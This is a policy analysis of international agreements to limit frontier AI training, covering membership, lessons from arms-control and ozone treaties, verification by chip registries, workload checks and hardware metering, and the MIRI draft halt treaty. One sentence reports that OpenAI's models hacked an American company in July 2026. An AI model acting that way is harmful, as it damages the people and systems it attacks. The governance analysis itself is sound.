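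A country outside the agreement could fairly call it a cartel, because a few sellers would jointly decide who may buy and on what terms. The United States and its partners would control the chip supply, write the standards and profit from the sales. Their own developers would face no real penalty for ignoring the rules, since nobody can threaten to cut off a supplier from its own product. If the sellers used certification to keep out commercial competitors or collect political favours, buyers would have strong reason to support a Chinese alternative.

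The objection is weaker if the suppliers accept the same inspections as everyone else and the agency, not the sellers, issues the certificates. A certified country would then have a right to buy. Countries have no such right today, and a change of policy in Washington can suddenly cut them off. Cartels also tend to fail because each member can profit by selling secretly. A public registry would make secret sales harder than they were under CoCom, which did not find out about the Toshiba sale for years.

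The reward would appeal to most countries. Huawei makes too few chips even for Chinese developers, so a government in the Gulf or Latin America has no other large supplier. China is the most important exception. When the United States offered it the H200 without asking for any safeguards, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying. It would be unlikely to accept inspectors in exchange for a chip it has already turned down, though it might if American developers had to admit inspectors too. The agreement therefore looks better suited to recruiting the third circle than to recruiting China.

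Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together, leaving agreements with adversaries until last. Starting with allies lets the group practise the safeguards and keep its combined bargaining power. However, China is making more of its own chips each year, so the offer of access will be worth less to it by the time the group negotiates with it.

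### The smallest group that could defeat the purpose

No single membership suits every restriction, but it always helps to state the restriction's purpose and then find the smallest group of states whose defection would defeat it. If one state could defeat the purpose alone, it has to take part, however hard it is to persuade. If several states could defeat it only by acting together, the agreement can survive without any one of them, so none of them should have a veto.

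For an American government dealing with China, the rule gives these answers:

| Purpose | Who could defeat it by staying out |
|---|---|
| Keep the most advanced lithography machines from China | The Netherlands alone |
| Keep older but still useful lithography machines from China | The Netherlands or Japan, each alone |
| Keep high-bandwidth memory from China | South Korea alone |
| Stop Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad | Any one country with enough data centres and electricity |
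| Slow the development of the most capable models | China alone |
| Keep a dangerous open-weight model from spreading | Any country whose developers could train and publish one |

The first three purposes require only a handful of allies, and a world conference would just slow them down. Taiwan is so closely tied to the American chip controls that it can hardly leave. The fifth purpose requires China's participation, however many allies join. Controls on open-weight models require the most members, because a model released in any country is available everywhere.

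States that are harmless individually can matter together. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China. The other 18 percent, nearly twice China's share, would not threaten a pact between Washington and Beijing if it were spread over dozens of countries. But a developer that could rent half of it would have almost as much new compute as all of China. The two governments could leave most of those countries out of the pact if enough of the large hosts agreed to refuse such customers.

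Which states have to take part also changes as the technology spreads. South Korea will lose its leverage over memory chips once Chinese manufacturers can meet China's needs, and a country that cannot train a frontier model today may be able to in three years. The House version of the MATCH Act would have officials review the list of chokepoint tools every year. An AI agreement could review its membership just as often and invite a new state before it is strong enough to set its own terms for joining.

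## Judging feasibility from past agreements

A government may know which states it needs but not whether they would agree. The best evidence available is the record of treaties in which rivals limited weapons and pollution, although none of those treaties dealt with a technology quite like AI. Economists have studied when a treaty can survive without anyone to enforce it, and political scientists have studied why two states often fail to sign a treaty that would benefit both.

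### Conditions for a treaty between rivals

No court can force a great power to comply with a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett has worked on this problem since *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A treaty is *self-enforcing* if every member does better by staying and complying than by leaving or cheating, given how the others will respond.

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett asks how many countries can sustain such a treaty. In the simplest version of the model, each country that cooperates gives up c and provides a benefit d to every country, including itself. Because c is larger than d, no country cooperates alone. If c is 3 and d is 2, a country that cooperates alone loses 1, two that cooperate gain 1 each, and three gain 3 each.

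Two countries can sustain this treaty. If one leaves, the other would lose 1 by carrying on alone, so it stops too, and the country that left gives up its gain of 1. With three countries, the same threat fails because if one leaves, the other two still gain 1 each by carrying on. The country that left then gets 4 without contributing, compared with 3 as a member. The largest group that can sustain full cooperation is c/d + 1, rounded down, which here is two.

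For about 200 countries to pass this test, c must be at least 199 times d. Each country's net gain is then at most d, about half a percent of what it gives up to cooperate. Barrett concludes that the whole world can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it. Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma always pass the test, even if each gains almost as much as it gives up. That favours starting with the United States and China, although the model assumes identical countries.

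A treaty can also change the payoffs. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty must get countries to join, to comply, and to change their behaviour substantially in doing so. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, failed all three tests. A country that emitted too much was supposed to make up the excess plus 30 percent in the next period. But it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to join, so in effect it could set its own penalty.

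The World Trade Organization instead lets the injured party retaliate. After the United States imposed illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, and the United States lifted its tariffs before the European ones took effect. Offers to do more if others did the same have worked less well. The Europeans made such offers on climate in 1992 and again before Kyoto. Other rich countries rejected both, and the Europeans then did less than they had offered.

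States must also agree on terms before they can enforce them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows that an agreement both sides expect to last can be easier to enforce but harder to reach. Each side has more to lose by cheating, but it also bargains harder because it will have to live with the terms for longer.

Haggling differs from what political scientists call a *relative-gains problem*, in which a state refuses a beneficial deal because its rival would grow stronger and later use that strength against it. Fearon points out that this problem should block an agreement only if the two sides cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance of power between them.

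Whether states can check on each other affects what they try to negotiate. In the 1950s the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory as a cover for spying. The two superpowers failed for six years to agree on a nuclear test ban that included underground tests. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. Reconnaissance satellites later made it possible to limit missiles.

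Domestic opponents can also block a deal. American military chiefs had no veto over President Eisenhower's arms policy, but they could testify against it in Congress.

Together, these findings suggest six conditions for an agreement between rivals:

1. Both sides fear a harm that they cannot prevent alone.
2. Only a few states are indispensable.
3. The gains do not tip the balance of power between them.
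4. Each side can detect cheating in time to respond.
5. Penalties or rewards outweigh the gain from cheating or staying out.
6. The domestic groups that could block the deal can live with it.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978 without waiting for a treaty. World production fell for a few years, then rose again as other uses grew. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

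The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits on producing and consuming CFCs, and later amendments turned them into a phase-out. Developing countries got easier limits at first but had to reach the same end point. From 1990 rich countries paid developing countries' extra costs through a Multilateral Fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. The protocol banned members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. Barrett considers the threat of this ban credible because the ban also kept production from moving to non-members. The threat was so effective that members never had to carry it out.

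The chemical companies could accept the treaty because they were best placed to make the substitutes. Governments report their own production and trade, but monitoring stations also measure the gases in the air, so a country cannot easily hide large-scale production.

Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* credits the Montreal Protocol with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the protocol changed what states did, contrary to some economists' argument that voluntary treaties merely record what states would have done anyway. But Barrett calls the starting conditions unusually favourable, since ozone loss harmed every country and substitutes were fairly cheap.

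### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent this, and neither had to give up any weapons to do it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear sites. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament.

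IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material and compare it with each country's records. For plutonium that a state could quickly turn into a weapon, they aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month. For the first two decades they mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq, a member, had been running a secret weapons programme. The agency then introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

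*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* says that states were willing to admit inspectors because they feared nuclear war. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, a withdrawal the United Nations does not recognise as legitimate, and tested a bomb in 2006. The number of nuclear states is low partly because the United States protected allies such as Japan and West Germany.

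The NPT survived even though some countries refused to join, because none of them could single-handedly undo what the others had gained. A limit on the most capable AI models would not survive if China or the United States refused to join.

### The INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed new missiles that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. In 1979 NATO offered to negotiate, and threatened to station new American missiles in Europe if the talks failed. The American missiles arrived in late 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Talks resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

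By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, leaving neither side with any. NATO's deployment had given the Soviet leaders a reason to trade, which supports the view that a unilateral measure can serve as a bargaining chip. But the agreement took eight years from NATO's decision to deploy, and it required a change of leadership in Moscow.

Each government declared its missiles and bases. Inspectors checked the declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed, made short-notice visits and kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country. A total ban made their work easier, because finding a single missile would prove a violation.

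The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, so none were in place when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. It also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such missiles and had built many.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks, though no other state had promised anything in return. His advisers considered these weapons slow and unpredictable, and thought a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed them. The United States therefore gave up little, so the renunciation barely met the first condition for the worst of both worlds.

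It also helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped that demand in 1971. The convention opened for signature the next year and took effect in 1975.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a parallel with AI and warns that agreements on military AI may add little security unless states can credibly verify compliance.

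The Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped. Without inspections, Nixon's example did not convince the people running the Soviet programme.

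### Failed talks leave fewer records

Anyone who studies only signed treaties will overestimate how often rivals cooperate. Suppose that 100 dangerous rivalries lead to 20 serious negotiations and 10 treaties. Half of the negotiations succeed, but only a tenth of the rivalries produce a treaty. The 80 rivalries without serious negotiations leave no draft texts for historians to study, and in some of them the two sides don't negotiate because both know they could not enforce a deal.

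Fearon calls this a selection effect, and it also distorts the record of compliance. States generally keep the treaties they sign, but they may be signing only treaties that require little of them. Fearon suggests starting from an issue instead of a treaty and asking whether leaders believed they were giving up large benefits because they could not enforce a deal.

When he applies this to the 1950s, he finds that the lack of inspections explains only part of the failure. American leaders also thought they would win an arms race. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in 1955 that the Soviet bloc "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". Dulles thought the United States could get better terms by holding out.

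The four treaties are therefore better evidence of what helped rivals to agree than of the odds that Washington and Beijing will do so.

### Scoring AI

The scores below are for a limit on training the most capable models, the agreement that would slow the race most.

| Condition | Score in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A harm both sides fear | Partly met | Leaders in both countries speak of keeping AI under human control, but many American officials fear losing the race more than an accident |
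| Few indispensable parties | Met for now | American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models |
| Gains that do not tip the balance | Not met | The United States has about seven times China's compute, so almost any cap favours one side |
| Checks that work in time | Not met | The two governments have agreed on no inspections, and outsiders can see a data centre but not what it is training |
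| Penalties or rewards that outweigh cheating | Partly met | Each side can cut off supplies the other needs, but Beijing has turned down American chips and neither side has tied its supplies to AI safety |
| Domestic groups that can live with the deal | Partly met | Two leading American developers want a slowdown that also binds competitors, while the White House opposes a pause and Chinese developers have made no similar request |

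A limit on training fully meets only one condition, so it resembles the disarmament proposals of the 1950s more than the INF Treaty. Balance is especially hard to achieve. If the United States and China froze their compute at present levels, China would accept a sevenfold disadvantage for as long as the treaty lasted. If both accepted the same cap on the largest training run, China could match the best American model, but the United States could still run many more copies of its own. Negotiators would have to trade one advantage against the other, as the INF negotiators did when they accepted unequal cuts.

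Narrower agreements look more feasible. If both countries promised to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, few companies would lose money, and neither country would gain an advantage as long as both complied. Compliance would still be difficult to verify, but a state has less reason to cheat when it gives up little by keeping its promise. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that proposals for AI arms control often focus on specific capabilities because broad bans and software are hard to verify. According to some proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), bilateral treaties are more feasible in the shorter term than multilateral ones.

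Shared fear has changed the most since 2025. In February of that year, Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the September summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

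The November meeting in Shenzhen was similar. Treasury Secretary Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), neither government has explained how this would work.

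The two presidents remained far apart on limits for developers. Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Trump warned against rules that would "stifle" the industry, days after his government tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips (Business Standard, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*). The two governments have therefore come closer to agreement on preventing misunderstandings and on military use than on restraining their companies.

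Domestic support has also grown. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began asking for limits that would apply to everyone, much as a manufacturer might accept a CFC ban that also covered its competitors. However, the chemical companies had substitutes to sell, whereas an AI developer has no obvious replacement for a more capable model.

The balance has shifted because Chinese models are closer to the best American ones, but the gap in compute remains large. Incentives for a bargain over chips have weakened since Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200. But China's rare-earth controls showed that it could punish the United States for breaking a deal. The number of indispensable states and the difficulty of checking compliance have changed little, although Congress is close to requiring a way to track exported chips.

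### The sceptics' case

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that no terms would make an agreement worthwhile. In their account, China takes the benefits of agreements and uses state power to escape the obligations, whereas American law makes American companies comply. They add that Beijing knows it is behind in models and hardware, so it would welcome a treaty that slowed its rivals while it secretly sped up.

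They see precedents in Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record in the Cold War. The other signatories knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to punish them, so better inspection would not have saved that treaty.

The two authors offer thin evidence on China itself. They cite one example of its conduct under trade agreements, the decline of the American telecommunications company Lucent. For its conduct in technology, they cite an essay by Hochberg. A stronger example is China's 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Intrusions seemed to fall at first, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

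China's record under the Montreal Protocol is more mixed. After 2012, scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising when they should have been falling. Measurements from South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using CFC-11 to make foam. Beijing cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. Outsiders could measure CFCs in the air without China's help, whereas China could deny hacking much more easily. This suggests that the quality of the checks matters at least as much as China's general reputation.

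Beijing has its own reasons for distrust. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to join only if it gains an advantage over others, but a self-enforcing treaty can work without goodwill if China prefers compliance to the consequences of cheating. Their argument about the difference between the two political systems is stronger. American employees can take evidence of cheating to reporters, Congress or the courts at less risk than Chinese employees, so American negotiators would need more intrusive checks on China.

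#### A technology with too many uses

Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that inspectors could check anything useful. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. They add that sharing civilian technology can spread weapons. Under Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, from 1953, the United States offered other countries nuclear materials and training, and some of that help ended up in weapons programmes. The same could happen if suppliers gave countries AI chips in return for accepting safeguards.

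They would have the United States deny chips, cloud access and expertise to China instead. But denial also requires officials to find out where chips go, which the authors themselves say governments now do badly. Under a treaty, inspectors would have the harder job of also counting the chips that China makes for itself, but it would help that China had agreed to let them in.

Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the chokepoints will last five to ten years, so the American bargaining position may be stronger now than later. Dulles wanted to hold out for better terms, and the Soviet economy did eventually fail, but only after three more decades of arms racing. If dangerous AI systems arrive within a few years, waiting for China to give in would take too long.

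#### Money and speed

Governments could scrap their INF missiles without opposition from commercial customers. AI earns money for companies and is used by hospitals and armies, so a limit would face far more opposition. A treaty could reduce that opposition by leaving existing models on sale and restricting only the training of more capable ones. Companies would still lose future products, and a government that expected AI to transform its economy might consider the loss too great.

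AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. The INF talks lasted six years, long enough for today's developers to release many generations of models. But a treaty can change quickly once it exists. Members of the Montreal Protocol adjusted or amended it seven times in its first eleven years.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends limits for a fixed first period. After that, a new organisation, founded at the start of the period, would specify when developers could safely go further. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. By Fearon's reasoning, a short first period should make the terms easier to settle, because neither side would be bound by them for long. It would also weaken enforcement, because a state that expected the limits to end soon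 would have less to lose by cheating.

#### No shared disaster

The superpowers signed the test ban less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and governments agreed to limit CFCs two years after learning of the ozone hole. AI has not caused a comparable shock in both the United States and China. OpenAI's models hacked an American company in July 2026, but Chinese leaders could see that as an American problem.

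Governments have sometimes acted before a disaster. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet settled whether CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and negotiators relied largely on forecasts of damage. Nixon also renounced biological weapons without an attack to prompt him, but the United States gave up little by doing so. Both countries would have to give up much more under a limit on training, so their leaders would probably need stronger evidence of danger than they have now. An accident could provide that evidence, but it might also end the talks if each government blamed the other.

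## Choosing limits that can be checked

Outsiders can see a data centre but not what developers are training there, which makes a limit on training hard for rivals to accept. Negotiators can demand more access or choose a limit that inspectors can check with less access. Inspectors can check some limits by doing little more than counting chips, while checking others would expose a company's research to a foreign government.

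### What inspectors would need to see

| Limit | What somebody has to observe | Who could do it | How intrusive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Chips leaving factories, reaching data centres and staying there | Foreign or international inspectors, with chipmakers' help | Moderate: inspectors enter buildings but need not see any code |
| Size of training runs | How much calculation a data centre does, and how much of it is training | Inspectors with instruments inside the data centre | High: some checks use the developer's models and data |
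| Automated AI research | Which research jobs AI agents run, for how long and on how many chips | Inspectors inside the laboratory | Very high: the work itself is a trade secret |
| Release of dangerous models | Test results for the model that the public will get | Anyone for an open-weight model, a testing institute for others | Low to moderate |
| Incident reporting | Incidents that a company or government has kept quiet | Employees, regulators and intelligence agencies | Low, until somebody disputes a report |

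Outsiders can freely test an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 only once it is public, which is too late to stop a release that breaks a limit. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, testers also have to confirm that they were given the version customers use. Tests of public products don't cover models that a company or an army uses only internally.

Under an incident-reporting rule, a government can investigate an accident that its rival reports, but it cannot easily show that there were no others. The rule is still worth adopting early, because a state gives up little by obeying it and loses little if the other side cheats.

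### The weakest check

A RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. At that scale, inspectors can leave universities and home computers alone. To be confident that a country is complying, they have to establish four things:

1. Developers used their declared chips as they said they did.
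2. Those uses were allowed.
3. Developers did nothing else on a large scale with those chips.
4. The country has no other large collection of chips.

A cheater only has to defeat one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations on three of the checks but only 30 percent on the fourth, they have about a 30 percent chance of catching a careful cheater. That is slightly below the 32 percent at which cheating stopped being worthwhile in Gan's model.

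Inspectors can do the first three checks at data centres they know about. The fourth requires them to search the rest of the country or account for every chip that could be there.

### Counting chips

**Production and sales records** are the natural starting point, because so few factories make the parts. Inspectors would compare the output of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory with the number of finished chips, then follow the chips through the sales records of designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell. A chip registry like the one in Belfield's plan would tell them where each chip should be, and they would check a random sample in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods by readiness and classes a registry as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no new science. Finding chips that companies sold before the registry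 began would be harder.

**Data-centre registries** could draw on cloud companies' billing records, which already show which customer uses which chips and for how long. A regulator could collect this information today. But each company has records only of its own customers, and a developer that owns its data centre would not appear in any of them.

**Satellite images and power readings** can reveal large undeclared sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, along with substations and transmission lines that are visible from space. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Power readings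 alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often they would raise a false alarm.

Location checks use the speed of light to show that a chip is within a certain distance of a server. The server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so the method is better suited to catching smugglers than to policing a government that holds the chips.

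In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training a single model across several sites. A search for one enormous building could miss such a project.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

On-site inspection is possible now. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and seals, and return to check whether anything has moved. The IAEA does this for nuclear material with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. But counting the chips in a server hall does not show an inspector what they are computing.

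A fairly simple remedy is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The method will weaken as developers learn to train over slow connections. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet links, though it is unclear whether this can work for the largest models.

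**Checks on workloads** test whether a developer's account of its work is true. During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors randomly pick stretches of training between copies, repeat the calculations and see whether they get nearly the same result. This sampling catches large violations much more reliably than small ones. If the developer has falsified 5 percent of the stretches and repeating a falsified stretch always exposes it, 60 random repeats have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If it has falsified only 0.5 percent, the chance is 26 percent.

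Inspectors would have to do this on computers that both governments trusted, and nobody has built a suitable cluster. They would also need better ways to detect faked training records. Power sensors could help by showing whether a data centre did more computing than it declared, and network devices could sample the data passing between chips. Owners could add either to existing hardware, but precise checks might require millions of devices, and the inspected country would worry that some were being used to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, public design and take apart a random sample of the devices to check them.

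Software can also classify computing jobs automatically, and in one cooperative setting it recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy. If it also mistook 5 percent of other jobs for training, 1,000 such jobs would produce 50 false alarms. Researchers have not systematically tested this kind of software against people trying to fool it.

**Features built into chips** would provide the most information. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then sign a record of everything the chip ran. Confidential computing lets an outsider run an agreed test on a model without seeing the model, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. In April 2026, Ansari reported that these features could not yet cover jobs that run on many AI chips at once, such as frontier training.

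They are also not secure enough for rivals to rely on. Intel reported that researchers found 55 flaws in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. A hardware flaw usually lasts for the life of the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that can meter their own use, and another four years for enough to reach data centres. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

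Chips do not need to be tamper-proof. A government with a specialised laboratory could alter a few, but altering thousands would be impractical. Ansari thinks it is enough if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, and worries more about a government hiding a flaw in the design or at the factory, where it would affect every chip.

### Employees as a source of evidence

Large projects involve many people who might report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues would let employees see some of their company's confidential declarations so that they could recognise a false one. They would also have employees meet inspectors regularly in person, so that their government could not easily prevent contact. Scher and colleagues would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum.

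Governments could quickly and cheaply set up a programme for employees to report secret AI projects, but nobody knows how well it would work against a small, loyal team. The United States could expect fewer reports than China, because Chinese employees would face greater risk for reporting. AI may also make the programme less effective by reducing the number of engineers a secret project needs.

| Method | Readiness | Cost or time | Main weakness |
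|---|---|---|---|
| Production records and chip registry | Trade data now, registry soon | Years of old sales to reconstruct | Chips sold before the registry began |
| Satellites and power readings | Now, for large sites | Governments already have the satellites | Small sites, and no view of the work |
| On-site inspection | Now | Many trained inspectors | No view of the calculations |
| Location checks | Soon | Under $1 million over several years | Stolen keys |
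| Whistleblowers and interviews | Now | Low | Small or loyal teams |
| Workload checks with added devices | Needs research | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Metering built into chips | Needs research | About 5.5 to 8 years in all | The inspected state has the chips |

### The MIRI draft: a halt led by the United States and China

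Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a complete treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, while letting people keep using existing models. MIRI is a research group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

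- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, it bans training a new model. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, which could use only techniques on an agreed list.
- **Below 10²² FLOP**, developers could train without permission.
- **For models that already exist**, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP.

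Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. This timetable is optimistic even by the standard of the proposal's own plan for finding the clusters, which starts with the largest on the first day but allows two years for the smallest.

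The draft also bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Developers could still work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to monitor many of them.

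A council of the United States and China would run the agreement. It could order an inspection of a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. However, the council would decide by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The power to inspect would therefore be weakest against the two countries that matter most, although a veto would arouse suspicion and each government could still use its spies and satellites.

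Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a dangerous project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that had not signed, and other members would agree not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Threats of force might deter a small state but are much less credible between two nuclear powers. Beijing would be unlikely to accept in advance that Washington could bomb its data centres.

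### A chip inventory with 1 percent missing

Whether inspectors could enforce the 10²⁴ limit depends on how many chips they might overlook. Suppose China has as much compute as two million H100s, roughly the total that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies. Inspectors add up recorded production and imports, subtract the chips that owners have exported or destroyed, and compare the result with the chips they can find. The accuracy of such records is unknown, but if the error were 1 percent, inspectors could not tell whether 20,000 missing chips were a bookkeeping mistake or were in a secret data centre.

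Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. One H100 therefore does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, which gives these results:

| Error in the records | H100s that could be missing | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Training possible in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 6 days | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1% | 20,000 | 14 hours | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
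| 5% | 100,000 | 3 hours | 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

If the chip register were off by 1 percent, the missing chips could be used between updates to train a model with about 50 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3. That is an upper estimate, because the chips would need fast connections and at least 14 megawatts of power. If they were all in one place, satellites would probably detect them.

To be sure that hidden chips could not reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, inspectors could lose track of no more than 32 H100s, or 0.0016 percent of the total. No realistic set of sales records is that accurate. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, they could lose track of 32,000, or 1.6 percent. A higher limit is much easier to enforce, but it lets developers legally build more dangerous models.

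The same percentage error would leave more chips unaccounted for in the United States, which has seven times as much compute as China. An error of 1 percent could mean 140,000 missing H100s, so Beijing would have good reason to demand more accurate records than Washington did.

Existing chips are a bigger problem than errors in new records. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate differ by 1.3 million H100s. Perfect records from now on would not narrow that range, so inspectors would also need searches, interviews and intelligence to find the older chips.

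### Better algorithms lower the compute needed

Even an accurate inventory gets less useful as researchers find ways to train equally good models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in three years a developer could use 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to match a model trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP.

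The limit on unmonitored clusters would then fail. Sixteen H100s now need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but after three years of such progress they could produce an equally capable model in 27 days. To restore the two-year delay, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to less than one, which would mean monitoring individual computers. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

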